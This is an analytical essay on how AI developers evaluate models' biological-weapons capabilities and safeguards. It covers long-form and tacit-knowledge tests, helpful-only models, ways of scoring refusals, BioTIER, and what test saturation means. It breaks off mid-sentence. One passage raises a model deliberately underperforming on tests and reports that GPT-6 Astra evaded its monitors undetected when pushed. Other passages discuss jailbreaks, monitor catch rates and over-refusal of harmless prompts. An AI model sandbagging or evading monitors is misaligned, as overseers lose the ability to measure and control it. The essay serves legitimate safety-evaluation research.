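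For the o1 card, OpenAI also asked 46 biologists with PhDs to compare pairs of answers to the long-form questions, with one answer from a model and the other from a human expert. The biologists judged which was more accurate, which was easier to understand, and which described a procedure that would be easier to carry out in a laboratory. They made thousands of comparisons covering seven versions of GPT-4o and the o1 models.

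The human answers came from the GPT-4o trial earlier that year, in which some experts had used only the internet. OpenAI drew each answer at random from those experts' three highest-scoring responses, which set a tougher standard than the average expert's answer. It also formatted the answers to reduce differences in style. The version of o1 without safety training won 75% of comparisons on accuracy, 69% on understanding and 80% on ease of execution. OpenAI described GPT-4o as competitive with the experts on all three.

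A win rate of 75% on accuracy means that the evaluators preferred o1's answer three times out of four. It does not measure what share of o1's answer was correct, or how much better it was than the other answer. o1's answer wins if it contains one mistake fewer, even when both answers would fail in practice.

The result for ease of execution is the most striking and probably the least reliable. Nobody tried the procedures out. The evaluators had relevant training, but they judged each procedure by reading it, and clear writing can make a hard procedure look easy.

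There were also only three human answers for each question, which the large number of comparisons makes easy to miss. The same answers must have appeared many times, so one weak answer could raise every model's win rate. More human answers, rather than more evaluators, would have fixed this.

OpenAI combined the stages into a single win rate, which may have concealed the problem with ideation. A model that won 85% of comparisons on four stages and 35% on the fifth would average 75% if each stage counted equally. The exercise is still useful evidence about the autograder, because people who had no part in its design also found o1 strong on these questions. The high marks for the physical stages were therefore probably not due only to the autograder's bias toward answers from related models.

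OpenAI also gave six biologists access to o1 for a week while they answered the questions themselves. All six said it sped up their searches, and two said it was significantly helpful in providing information they wouldn't have found online. They also found that it sometimes made up details. Because the test had only six participants and no comparison group, it shows that the experts found the model useful, but not how much it improved their answers.

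### The multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge

OpenAI and Gryphon built a companion multiple-choice test, which needs no autograder. It covers the same five stages and focuses on points where a lack of practical knowledge would hold someone up. The tacit-knowledge questions are meant to be obscure to people outside the field, who would have to track down a paper's authors or know someone in the field to find the answer. The troubleshooting questions are meant to be answerable only by people who have tried the procedure.

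OpenAI has compared models with three expert baselines on this test. The median expert scored 57%, and an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%. The consensus baseline, which uses the experts' most common answer to each question, is 80%. It beats nearly all the individual experts because they tend to make different mistakes, so the most common answer can be right even when many of them are wrong.

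All the models in the o1 card beat the median expert, but none reached the consensus score. Deep research scored 68%, or 72% with browsing. In April 2025, every model OpenAI plotted except o3-mini scored above the 80th percentile, and browsing added 7 points for o3 but nothing for o4-mini. In August, OpenAI found that GPT-5 did not outscore o3. No model tested by then had beaten the consensus score.

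According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the test has 60 questions with four choices each, so blind guessing would score about 25%. If the test was the same size in 2025, the median expert and the expert at the 80th percentile scored about four questions apart. The standard error for a model that scores 70% on 60 questions is about 6 percentage points. The difference between deep research's 68% and 72% is therefore too small to interpret, and rankings of models that score within a few points of each other mean little.

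GPT-6 Astra's score shows how hard the test has become to interpret. Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly (63.33%), which is no better than the 80th-percentile expert. When OpenAI counted refusals and partial answers as successes, the score rose to 54 (90.00%). Astra's true score lies somewhere between the two. It would have needed only 10 of the 16 extra questions to match the experts' consensus, and it got 38 of the other 44 right. It could probably beat the consensus if it answered everything, unless the questions it declined were much harder than the rest. OpenAI said the test could be saturated and that the company was considering retiring it.

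Multiple-choice questions can be graded reliably, but they give the model a list of answers that someone in a laboratory would not have. OpenAI therefore also wrote 50 open-ended questions for the o1 system card, based on problems that virologists and molecular biologists had run into in their own work. The o1 models beat GPT-4o by at least 11 points. OpenAI treated this set only as background evidence because it had to grade each answer against an ideal response.

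### Whether OpenAI still uses the long-form questions

The GPT-5 card of August 2025 is the last of OpenAI's main cards to clearly include the long-form questions. By December, OpenAI listed four biological tests for GPT-5.2: virology troubleshooting, open-ended questions about laboratory protocols, the tacit-knowledge set, and a newer test called TroubleshootingBench. In September 2026, it used the same four to judge whether GPT-6 Astra was High. The five stages remained only in the description of the tacit-knowledge set.

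OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), from the end of October, also has no long-form set. It includes three of the four tests under nearly the same names, and a test called "Biorisk knowledge" in place of the tacit-knowledge set. These two are probably the same test, because Infobae reported that Astra scored 63.3% on "Biorisk knowledge", which matches the tacit-knowledge result, and both have a threshold of 80%.

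The evidence for GPT-6.2 is less certain. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate headings for High-level tests, Critical-level tests and "additional informational assessments", but the headings don't name the tests in each group. Turner listed three biological tests that were new to him. None was a set of questions on the five stages, but his list would have left out any older test. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted that results on the High-level tests had fallen slightly, and OpenAI again rated both models High. There is no sign that the long-form questions have come back.

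## Models without refusals and the models that are released

Most of the stage scores that OpenAI has published come from helpful-only models, which don't refuse requests and which the public never used. OpenAI's older reports call them "pre-mitigation" models, and SecureBio calls them "railfree". Developers test them to find out what a released model could do for an attacker if its safeguards failed.

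A language model gets most of its knowledge from an early phase of training on large amounts of text. A later phase, post-training, teaches it to follow instructions and, if the public will use it, to refuse some of them. A developer can make a helpful-only version by leaving out the refusal training, or by further training a model that refuses until it stops. OpenAI wrote in December 2024 that its pre-mitigation o1 models had different post-training from the launched ones and lacked their additional safety training. Its 2025 system cards mention only "custom post-training", so outsiders can't tell how closely a helpful-only model resembles the released one in other ways.

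OpenAI also filters some harmful material out of its models' training data. This filtering applies to both the helpful-only and released versions, so a helpful-only score already reflects it. The score estimates what the model could do without refusals or outside filters, which may be less than it could do if OpenAI had taken no precautions.

Testing the helpful-only version is useful even though attackers don't get it, because people find jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse) and companies sometimes loosen their safeguards after release. OpenAI rated o1's risk separately with and without safety training, and gave both versions the same rating to err on the side of caution.

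### Capability, willingness and outside filters

A single score can mix capability, willingness and protection by filters. Capability is what the model can do when it attempts the task. Willingness is how often it attempts the task when the request looks dangerous. Protection by filters is how often a separate system blocks the request or the answer. The score reflects different components depending on what the testers switched off.

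| What the testers use | Model refuses? | Outside filters? | What a low score could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model, filters off | No | No | The model can't do the task |
| Released model, filters off | Yes | No | It can't do the task, or it declined |
| Full product | Yes | Yes | It can't do the task, it declined, or a filter stopped it |

The helpful-only versions of o3 and o4-mini scored above 20% on every stage of the test. The versions OpenAI was about to launch refused every operational planning step, so their low scores on those steps reflected refusal.

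Refusals also affected the comparison in which biologists chose between o1's answers and those of human experts. OpenAI gave no overall win rates for the released versions because they consistently refused to answer on certain stages. An expert's answer would nearly always beat a refusal, so an overall rate would have reflected how often the model refused as well as how good its biology was when it answered.

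GPT-5 refused every prompt in SecureBio's agentic and long-form tests, so SecureBio needed a helpful-only version to measure its ability on them. According to OpenAI, that version did about as well as the helpful-only version of o3. On one long design exercise, the two scored 0.825 and 0.830 out of 1.

Filters need to be tested separately. When OpenAI released o3, it introduced a monitor, a separate model that reads conversations and can block answers about biological or chemical threats. Red-teamers spent about a thousand hours and flagged 309 unsafe conversations. In OpenAI's simulation, the monitor missed four of these, a catch rate of 98.7%. Unsafe conversations are the right sample because a filter matters most when the model has failed to refuse. But the simulation did not include attackers who change their approach after being blocked, and OpenAI said it relied on human monitoring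 to deal with them.

Later products have more layers of protection. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safety training, classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes, scans of some conversations, and automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across several conversations. A test that sends the model single questions could miss most of this protection, so it would be a poor test of the product's safety, though it might still be a good test of what the model knows.

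### How to score a refusal

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 55 right. Model B refuses 40 and gets 42 of the other 60 right.

| Treatment of refusals | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 55% | 42% |
| Drop them | 55% | 70% |
| Report them separately | 55% right, none refused | 70% right of those answered, 40% refused |

Model A scores higher than Model B if refusals count as wrong, but lower if the testers exclude them. Neither method shows which model is more capable. If Model B had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 42% to 82%. For example, if the 40 refused questions were harder than the rest and Model B had answered 12 of them correctly, it would have scored 54%, almost the same as Model A.

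Counting refusals as wrong makes sense for measuring how much help a user gets from the model as it stands. It is misleading as a measure of capability, because a developer could lower the score by training the model to refuse more. Dropping refusals avoids that problem but biases the sample, because models tend to refuse the questions that look most dangerous, which may also be the ones that matter most to the test. Reporting both figures takes more space but lets readers work out the range themselves. OpenAI came close to this when it gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on the tacit-knowledge test.

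Whether refusals are dropped or counted as wrong can change how real models rank. In April 2026, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on World-Class Bio, a set of questions on rare biological knowledge. GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions and scored 57.2% on the rest, so counting refusals as wrong would lower its score to about 48%. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 refused about 5% and scored 53.2%. It therefore ranks below GPT-5.4 if refusals are dropped and above it if they count as wrong.

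Claude Opus 4 is a more extreme case. It refused over half of SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers ordinary laboratory methods, and over 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. On the questions it did answer, it scored higher than GPT-5.5, which got 56.2% on the first test and 64.7% on the second. The first result is decent evidence that Opus 4 is capable, but the second is very weak evidence because it rests on less than a tenth of the test, and the model's refusals determined which questions those were. SecureBio sensibly fades the points in its charts for models that refused more than a quarter of the questions, and adds a warning sign for those that refused more than 90%.

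These calculations depend on testers being able to tell a refusal from an answer, which has become harder. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe-completions, a kind of training that teaches the model to give as much help as it safely can, often by answering in general terms, where an older model would have refused outright. A grader with a rubric would give such an answer a few marks for the general points and none for the missing details, so it would look the same as a weak answer from a model that couldn't supply the details.

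Models also sometimes refuse and then help anyway. In an agentic test of protein design, GPT-5.5 opened with a refusal in every run of one task, but its average score on that task was above zero. It declined the task, suggested a safer alternative and then did work that met some of the original requirements. SecureBio left these runs out of its refusal-corrected score. That is reasonable for estimating what the model can do when it cooperates. But for judging protection, the content of an answer matters more than whether it opens with a refusal, and the corrected score omits help that a user would have received.

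### When the helpful-only version scores lower

In SecureBio's results for GPT-5 and o3, which OpenAI published in August 2025, the helpful-only version often scored lower than the ordinary one. This may be surprising, because the helpful-only version has the same knowledge and does not refuse.

| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5, helpful-only | o3 | o3, helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 37.7% | 42.0% | Not reported |
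| The same test, text questions only | 46.0% | 40.6% | 44.8% | 40.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 42.9% | 58.3% | 46.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 48.2% | 49.2% | 41.1% |
| World-Class Bio | 47.6% | 46.6% | 44.1% | 47.3% |

The helpful-only version scored lower in seven of the nine pairs. Refusals were rare or absent on these tests, so they did little to lower the ordinary versions' scores.

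Chance can explain the smallest gaps but not the largest. SecureBio ran each test ten times. On the Human Pathogen test, GPT-5's scores had a standard deviation of about 3 points from run to run in both versions, so the gap between the two averages has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The actual gap was 10.8 points, more than eight times the standard error. On World-Class Bio, GPT-5's gap of 1 point is smaller than its standard error, so chance is enough to explain it.

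The two versions also came from different checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. SecureBio labels the ordinary GPT-5 with the date 13 July and the helpful-only version with 26 July. Scores can change quite a lot between versions even when nobody has tried to remove refusals. The pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on World-Class Bio in April 2026, but OpenAI later reported a score of 59.7% for GPT-5.5. Some of this difference may come from SecureBio's settings or how it scored refusals. Even so, a difference of a few points between two checkpoints is not surprising.

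Different checkpoints are a less convincing explanation for the Human Pathogen test, where the helpful-only version scored 10.8 points lower for GPT-5 and 12.3 points lower for o3. Such similar drops suggest that making a helpful-only version somehow lowers the score. Perhaps the extra training damages other skills, or developers put less work into a version they will never sell. But general damage should also have lowered both models' scores on the Molecular Biology test, where only o3's score fell, by 8 points.

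The format of the questions may partly explain the results. World-Class Bio asks for written answers, and the helpful-only versions did about as well on it as the ordinary ones. The other tests are multiple-response, so the model has to select every correct option. A model that has started selecting slightly too many or too few options would lose many marks on such a test, even if it knew as much biology as before. This is only a guess, but SecureBio could check it by looking at which options the two versions chose.

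Answer length can have a similar effect on written tests. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one long virology exercise, below the 0.81 of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers than the older Claude Opus 4.7 and often skipped small steps that earned points under the rubric. Anthropic did not think the model had become less capable. OpenAI ran its own biological tests of GPT-5 with the model set to give the longest answers it was trained to give, and warned that changing this setting could change the scores. If helpful-only training makes a model's answers shorter, its score will fall for the same reason.

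Some caution may also survive the training. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 still considered refusing a small fraction of dual-use or harmful biology tasks, but did not think this affected its conclusions much. Leftover caution would fit the Human Pathogen results, since that test covers the most worrying material and both models' scores dropped most on it. It fits o3's drop on ordinary laboratory methods much less well. A model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in tests where OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could do this without being caught.

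Whatever the cause, testers shouldn't treat a helpful-only score as the upper limit. The simplest fix is to run both the helpful-only and released versions and keep the higher score on each test, as OpenAI did when it summarized SecureBio's results for GPT-5.6 Sol. Picking the higher of two noisy scores overstates the result a little. If both versions are equally good and each average has a standard error of 1 point, the higher one will be about half a point too high on average. In a safety test, that matters much less than underestimating the model by 10 points.

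This fix doesn't work when the ordinary version refuses everything, as GPT-5 did in SecureBio's agentic tests. That leaves the helpful-only score, which could be several points too low, judging by the static tests.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 depend on a similar assumption. Its red-teamers, trials with people and automatic tests on known weapons used an earlier helpful-only version. Anthropic used the final model for its automatic tests on novel weapons and for the crop-protection exercise, where refusals were not a problem. It never directly compared the two versions' performance, but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar.

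This probably doesn't matter for most of Anthropic's conclusions. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where the average expert scored 0.221, so a few more points would not change the conclusion. It would have mattered a little more on the long virology exercise, because Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable and Mythos 5 fell just short, but the company treated the model as meeting CB-1 anyway. Still, running one or two harmless tests on both versions would take little effort and would check what is now only an expectation.

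### GPT-5.6 Sol and BioTIER

Switching off the filters is not enough if the model itself still refuses. OpenAI disabled them for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, but the model refused so many of the protein-design tasks that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the rest.

For the next model, OpenAI gave SecureBio the representative launch candidate and a railfree version made from the same checkpoint. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for both, with the filters off. Using the same checkpoint removes one of the doubts about the GPT-5 comparison. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, also received the final checkpoint and a railfree version for its tests of software skills.

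The launch candidate set records on three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests, so refusals were clearly not limiting its performance there. In the protein-design test, it did better than any earlier model on the tasks it attempted but refused the highest-level planning steps. It also refused a task on screening DNA orders, on which the railfree version set a record. When the models had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, the launch candidate recovered 82% of the original performance on average. The railfree version reached 85%, according to OpenAI.

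After GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release, SecureBio used a different test, BioTIER, to assess the model's safeguards. The model answered 99% of safe prompts and refused 66% of high-risk ones, whereas the best models on this test refuse more than 90%. BioTIER measures the combined effect of a model's willingness to answer and its filters, not its capability, so a model with no knowledge of biology could get a perfect score by refusing the right prompts.

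SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 542 prompts, which fifteen specialists wrote in three sets. The first has 249 prompts on the most dangerous information, which SecureBio thinks a model should refuse to answer for anyone. The second has 149 on dual-use research, which a model should refuse to answer for the general public but may answer for verified researchers. The third has 144 harmless prompts, some of them close to dangerous topics, which a model should always answer.

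The 66% is hard to interpret if it covers both of the first two sets. A model that refused every prompt in the first set and none in the second would score about 63%, and a model that answered a third of the prompts in each set would score about 67%. The first model would be too permissive about research, while the second would give out some of the most dangerous information on the test. Separate figures for the two sets would show which of these models GPT-5.6 Sol is closer to. BioTIER also doesn't yet grade how useful the answers are, though SecureBio plans to add this.

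SecureBio has run BioTIER on 52 models from 10 developers. The share of dangerous prompts that a model refused ranged from under 10% to almost all. Nearly every model answered nearly every harmless prompt, and the lowest score on those prompts was 75%. The most cautious models refused more of the harmless prompts, but mostly ones close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous. Developers could therefore probably make many models safer without making them much less useful to biologists.

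Refusal rates can also change after release. Over about three months, SecureBio saw the refusal rate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rise by almost 30% after Google added refusals outside the model, with no loss on harmless prompts. The rates for GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 fell, and the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. A refusal score may therefore be out of date within weeks, whereas a capability score for a fixed set of weights should stay roughly valid for as long as people use them.

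Testers also have to keep the filters the same when they compare models. Before release, GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful BioTIER prompts than GPT-5.4. But only GPT-5.4's result included its outside filters, so SecureBio rightly declined to say which product was safer.

### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic now sells the same underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6 are a similar pair.

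Mythos is a product for approved users, not a helpful-only model. Life scientists get access through a program with its own safeguards, which are more permissive about biology. Anthropic makes a separate helpful-only version for testing.

Because the two products share a model, one capability assessment can cover both. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 met CB-1 but not CB-2, and chose the biological safeguards for Fable 5.1 on that basis. In June, it had similarly expected Fable 5 to be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because they had the same underlying model. A refusal rate measured on one product doesn't apply to the other, because their safeguards differ.

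Fable's main biology safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for requests or answers in restricted areas. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a classifier flags a request or answer, the request goes to Opus 5, a capable model with weaker biological skills, instead of being refused.

This creates a problem for anyone who tests Fable from the outside. Suppose Fable answers 40 of 100 biology questions and gets 80% of them right, while Opus 5 answers the other 60 and gets 60% right. The combined score is 68%, which is neither model's own score. If Anthropic then adjusted the classifiers so that Fable answered 80 of the questions, and both models kept the same success rates, the combined score would rise to 76%. A tester could easily mistake this for an improvement in the model, so testers need to know which model wrote each answer.

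Anthropic has changed the classifiers a lot. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked so that people could use the model for other work while it refined the safeguards. It knew this would frustrate many legitimate users. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced an update that, in its testing, cut the number of biology requests passed to Opus 5 by about 85%. Most of the newly allowed requests concerned health, education and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

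The November release, Fable 5.2, went further, with about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before. That could be true if the newly allowed requests were all harmless, but the number of blocks can't show this, because it also falls when a classifier starts missing dangerous requests. A test such as BioTIER, with separate scores for dangerous and harmless prompts, can distinguish the two cases.

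### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer's filters run on the developer's systems, so they don't protect a copy that runs elsewhere. Whoever has the weights can also train the model further to change what it refuses, and the developer can't recall or update the copies. For these models, the helpful-only version is the relevant one from the day of release. If a test counts an open-weight model's refusals as wrong answers, the lower score reflects a safeguard that users can remove.

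Open-weight models also refuse less to begin with. In SecureBio's tests, even the open model that refused most often refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts. SecureBio put the best open models only about four months behind the best closed ones, and argued that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable and permissive open models are freely available. These findings are a good reason to test open models as carefully as closed ones, but they are less persuasive as evidence that safeguards on closed models achieve little. Four months of protection from the most capable model may still be valuable, especially if defenders use the time.

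A closed model can lose its safeguards too, if someone steals the weights. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that a highly sophisticated and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards if it made a determined attempt. Anthropic did not think such states were making this a priority.

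## What it means when a stage saturates

In February and April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its long-form biorisk questions were close to saturation, although in the text it described the scores only as above 20% on every stage. Whether that makes sense depends on what saturation means, and people who test AI models use the word in at least four ways.

### Four meanings of saturation

A stage may be called saturated when scores are near the maximum, leaving little room for improvement, or when they exceed those of human experts. The term can also mean that scores have passed a threshold the developer set beforehand, or that the best models score so close together that the test no longer shows which is better.

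A test can be saturated in some of these senses and not in others. Suppose the five best models score between 61% and 64% on a test where experts average 40%, and the developer had set 50% as its threshold for concern. The models have beaten the experts, passed the threshold and scored close together, but a future model could still score up to 36 points higher.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a test saturated only when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and are approaching the highest score that seems attainable in practice. They call the test stagnated if the scores cluster well below that level, because a new kind of model may still pull ahead. They don't count reaching human level as saturation, since models can keep differing long after they overtake people.

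One measure of saturation is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error. A result near 1 means that the gap is too small to distinguish from noise. Of 60 language-model tests, 29 came out at 0.7 or higher, which counts as high or very high saturation on this measure.

That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To stop very large tests from dominating, they use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, as in the usual formula. On a 60-question test with top scores of 70% and 60%, their method gives a high index of about 0.84, while the usual formula gives a low one of about 0.26. When they tried both, the ranking of the tests barely changed, but only 18% of the tests stayed in the same band. The index also uses the best score so far as its ceiling, so it can't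 distinguish a solved test from one on which every model is stuck.

### Why a test with scores "above 20%" could be saturated

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) described an older test of refusals as relatively saturated because recent models scored almost perfectly on it. Scores on the long-form questions could also be near the maximum, since 20% was only a minimum, but "above 20%" would be a strange way to describe scores of 90%.

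The test still separated models, at least in February. Just before the remark about saturation, OpenAI wrote that its deep research model had meaningfully improved over earlier models.

Expert scores don't help much in interpreting the long-form results, because OpenAI's 2025 descriptions of those results mention no expert baseline. The nearest figures come from its 2024 trial with GPT-4o, which the blog Planned Obsolescence summarized later that year. Experts with only the internet scored 30–50%, while novices scored 20–30% without the model and 50–70% with it. If the questions and marking stayed the same, a score of 20% is about what a novice could get with a search engine, but the blog noted that they may have changed.

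The most likely explanation is that the scores had crossed a preset line. OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that it used "indicators" to map test results to possible levels of risk, and that its Safety Advisory Group looked more closely when a model reached or approached one. If 20% on every stage was such a line, the test had served its purpose once a model crossed it, however much higher scores could still go. This would also fit OpenAI's statement in April, directly after the remark about saturation, that the helpful-only models seemed able to combine information across all five stages.

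But OpenAI did not call 20% an indicator. It didn't explain why it drew the line there rather than at 10% or 50%, or what stage score would have counted as evidence for High. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, found that none of OpenAI's published biological tests had a clear risk threshold of its own. In July 2025, OpenAI again reported scores above 20% on each stage but left out the remark about saturation.

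Whatever "saturated" meant, the timing was a problem, because a test that stops being informative just below a threshold can't show when a model crosses it. In both February and April, OpenAI judged its models to be on the cusp of High but not there yet.

### What a rule-out test can show

A rule-out test is one that any model able to give the dangerous help in question would pass. Failing it is therefore good evidence that a model can't give that help. Passing is much weaker evidence that it can, just as passing a written driving test doesn't show that someone can drive.

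Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a new model could meaningfully help a novice. They expect 95% of models with that ability to pass the test, along with half of the models without it. Their estimate drops to about 1% if the new model fails, but rises only to about 17% if it passes. Now suppose models get better at written biology in general, until 90% of those without the ability pass too. A pass then raises the estimate only from 10% to 10.5%, which hardly justifies running the test.

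When a stage saturates, the developer loses an argument that the model is safe but doesn't gain an equally strong one that it is dangerous. Ho and Berg interpret public biology tests similarly. They consider a low score a good sign that a model adds little risk, but find a high score very ambiguous.

Anthropic followed this logic in 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3. It did so because better test results meant it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model could help people with basic scientific training develop weapons, though it had not shown that the model could. OpenAI made a similar decision for ChatGPT agent that July. It wrote that each recent improvement might look minor by itself, but that it believed such improvements could together carry a model past High.

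This is a sensible way to handle a serious risk, but it makes the choice of test very important. If the test is easy, a developer will lose its argument for safety early and may restrict useful models for years before they are dangerous, while a very hard test can leave it reassured for too long. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that companies had begun to make the second mistake, setting their thresholds so high that real virologists would count as no cause for concern.

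OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test is open to this objection. Its indicative threshold for High is the experts' consensus score, which nearly all individual experts fail to reach. A threshold above the typical expert's score could still be about right, because a model that matches a specialist on paper may be much less useful than a specialist in the laboratory, but no one has established how far above it should be.

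### The critique of OpenAI's o1-preview tests

When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it raised its rating for weapons risk from low to medium. Under the framework it used then, a high rating would have required extra safeguards before release. OpenAI justified choosing medium rather than high by saying that creating a threat takes hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace. A laboratory test was still in development, so OpenAI relied on three multiple-choice tests as early indicators.

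Planned Obsolescence asked whether each of OpenAI's tests was clearly easier than helping a novice, and whether o1-preview had clearly failed it. The tests would support OpenAI's conclusion only if both were true.

| Test | Clearly easier than helping a novice? | Did o1-preview clearly fail? |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory procedures) | Probably | No: 81%, against about 79% for experts with internet access |
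| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Plausibly, but the questions are secret | Unclear: about 69%, with no expert score published |
| Cloning Scenarios (planning multi-step work with DNA) | No | It fell short: 39%, against 60% for experts and 20% for guessing |

ProtocolQA would have been a good rule-out test, but o1-preview passed it. According to the blog, a score of 69% on the tacit-knowledge test might already match the experts. OpenAI later reported that an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, which supports this.

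Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 20-point gap between o1-preview and the experts on the 41 questions in Cloning Scenarios. But the test was designed to find out whether models could help professional biologists with new research. Its questions take experts 10 to 60 minutes each, even with special software. Some threats don't involve this kind of work, so a model could fail the test and still be useful to a novice.

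A model's failure on a test shows that it can't help a novice only if the test is clearly easier than giving that help. But models will soon pass tests that easy, and a test hard enough for them to keep failing may be harder than the help it is meant to represent. This way of ruling out risk works only while models still fail the easier tests, and that period may already have ended by late 2024.

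For a failure to show a model's limits, the model must also have had reasonable support during the test. On Cloning Scenarios, the experts had DNA software but o1-preview did not. When the US AI Safety Institute gave models such tools in a pilot study, the tools had no clear effect on Cloning Scenarios results. But months after GPT-4 Turbo's release, a team at Google raised the model's results on a hacking test from roughly 5–25% to 75–100% by connecting it to specialized debugging tools.

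A person can make a similar difference. GPT-4o scored about 0% by itself on OpenAI's long-form questions in September 2024, according to the blog, a month after OpenAI had reported large gains for novices who used it. OpenAI may have changed the test in between. If it didn't, the model's score of about 0% by itself did not rule out its being a great help to people.

According to the blog, it was unclear whether o1-preview met the definition of high risk, and OpenAI probably couldn't tell either. That seems right to me for the three tests, although OpenAI's broader claim about laboratory skills may still have been true. The critique was possible only because OpenAI had published more than most of its competitors.

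### Epoch AI's survey of developers' tests

In June 2025, Ho and Berg examined the biological tests of eight AI developers. Question-and-answer tests that a computer can grade made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Four of the developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not disclosed whether they had run any biological tests.

Three publicly described tests were the most common. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology. LAB-Bench, which includes ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, covers general research skills in biology. The biology and chemistry sections of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) test hazardous knowledge in a style that Ho and Berg compare to a science quiz.

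LAB-Bench and WMDP were largely saturated by the time of the survey. On most of the public biology tests plotted in the survey, models went from scoring below experts in early 2023 to scoring clearly above them little more than two years later. By then, models were approaching a perfect score on most of the tests.

Ho and Berg think the tests are too far from real work for saturated scores to establish that models can guide amateurs through making a weapon, though they consider it possible. In ProtocolQA, for example, the model has to find artificial errors added to a published procedure. Real mistakes may look quite different, and an attacker could download the correct version.

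They also point out that the tests don't answer skeptics who stress hands-on skill and access to laboratories. They give both objections some weight but suspect the one about skill is overstated, partly because expert virologists don't seem to treat hands-on skill as much more important than other obstacles. Answering either objection properly would probably take trials in real laboratories.

They concluded that the tests make it plausible that models can enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but are not strong evidence of it. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its safeguards for Opus 4. Someone who wanted proof of danger before accepting any restriction would conclude the opposite from the same results, so much of this disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof.

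Anthropic called the Virology Capabilities Test saturated because its models scored above the experts. Ho and Berg objected to that word. The best score at the time was o3's 43.8%, about twice the experts' average. For that to be near the highest achievable score, about half the questions would have to be faulty. Ho and Berg found this implausible because specialists had reviewed the questions carefully.

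Later results showed that the virology test could still separate models at least a year after Anthropic called it saturated. In 2026, SecureBio reported that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 had set a new record on the test, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 56%. SecureBio also found that models had passed the expert baselines across its wider collection of tests and kept improving. But Anthropic needed to know whether the virology test could still rule out dangerous help, and it can't do that once a model scores twice as high as specialists.

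### How much a perfect score proves

Even a perfect score leaves a lot of uncertainty if the test is short. If a model would get a share p of all questions of a certain kind right, its chance of getting n separate questions all right is pⁿ. The lowest plausible value of p is the one that makes this chance 5%. For more than about 30 questions, this value is close to 1 − 3/n.

| Number of questions, all answered correctly | Lowest plausible true rate |
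|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 300 | 99% |

Drug regulators rely on the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that if no patient in a trial had a certain side effect, the true risk could still be as high as 3 divided by the number of patients.

The rule also applies to a score of zero, which matters more for ruling out danger. A model that gets none of ten questions right could still have a true rate of about 26%. If a stage has only one question, as OpenAI's wording about the physical stages may imply, a right or wrong answer reveals little about the stage as a whole.

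OpenAI's margins of error don't reflect this problem, because they come from resampling the model's attempts. If every attempt succeeded, every resample gives 100% and the margin is zero, even though the model's true success rate may be lower. A model that gets a question right 95% of the time will succeed in all of four attempts about 81% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that its intervals can be too tight near 0% and 100% when there are few attempts.

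Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty. If a test has n questions and the model attempts each one K times, the variance of the average score is

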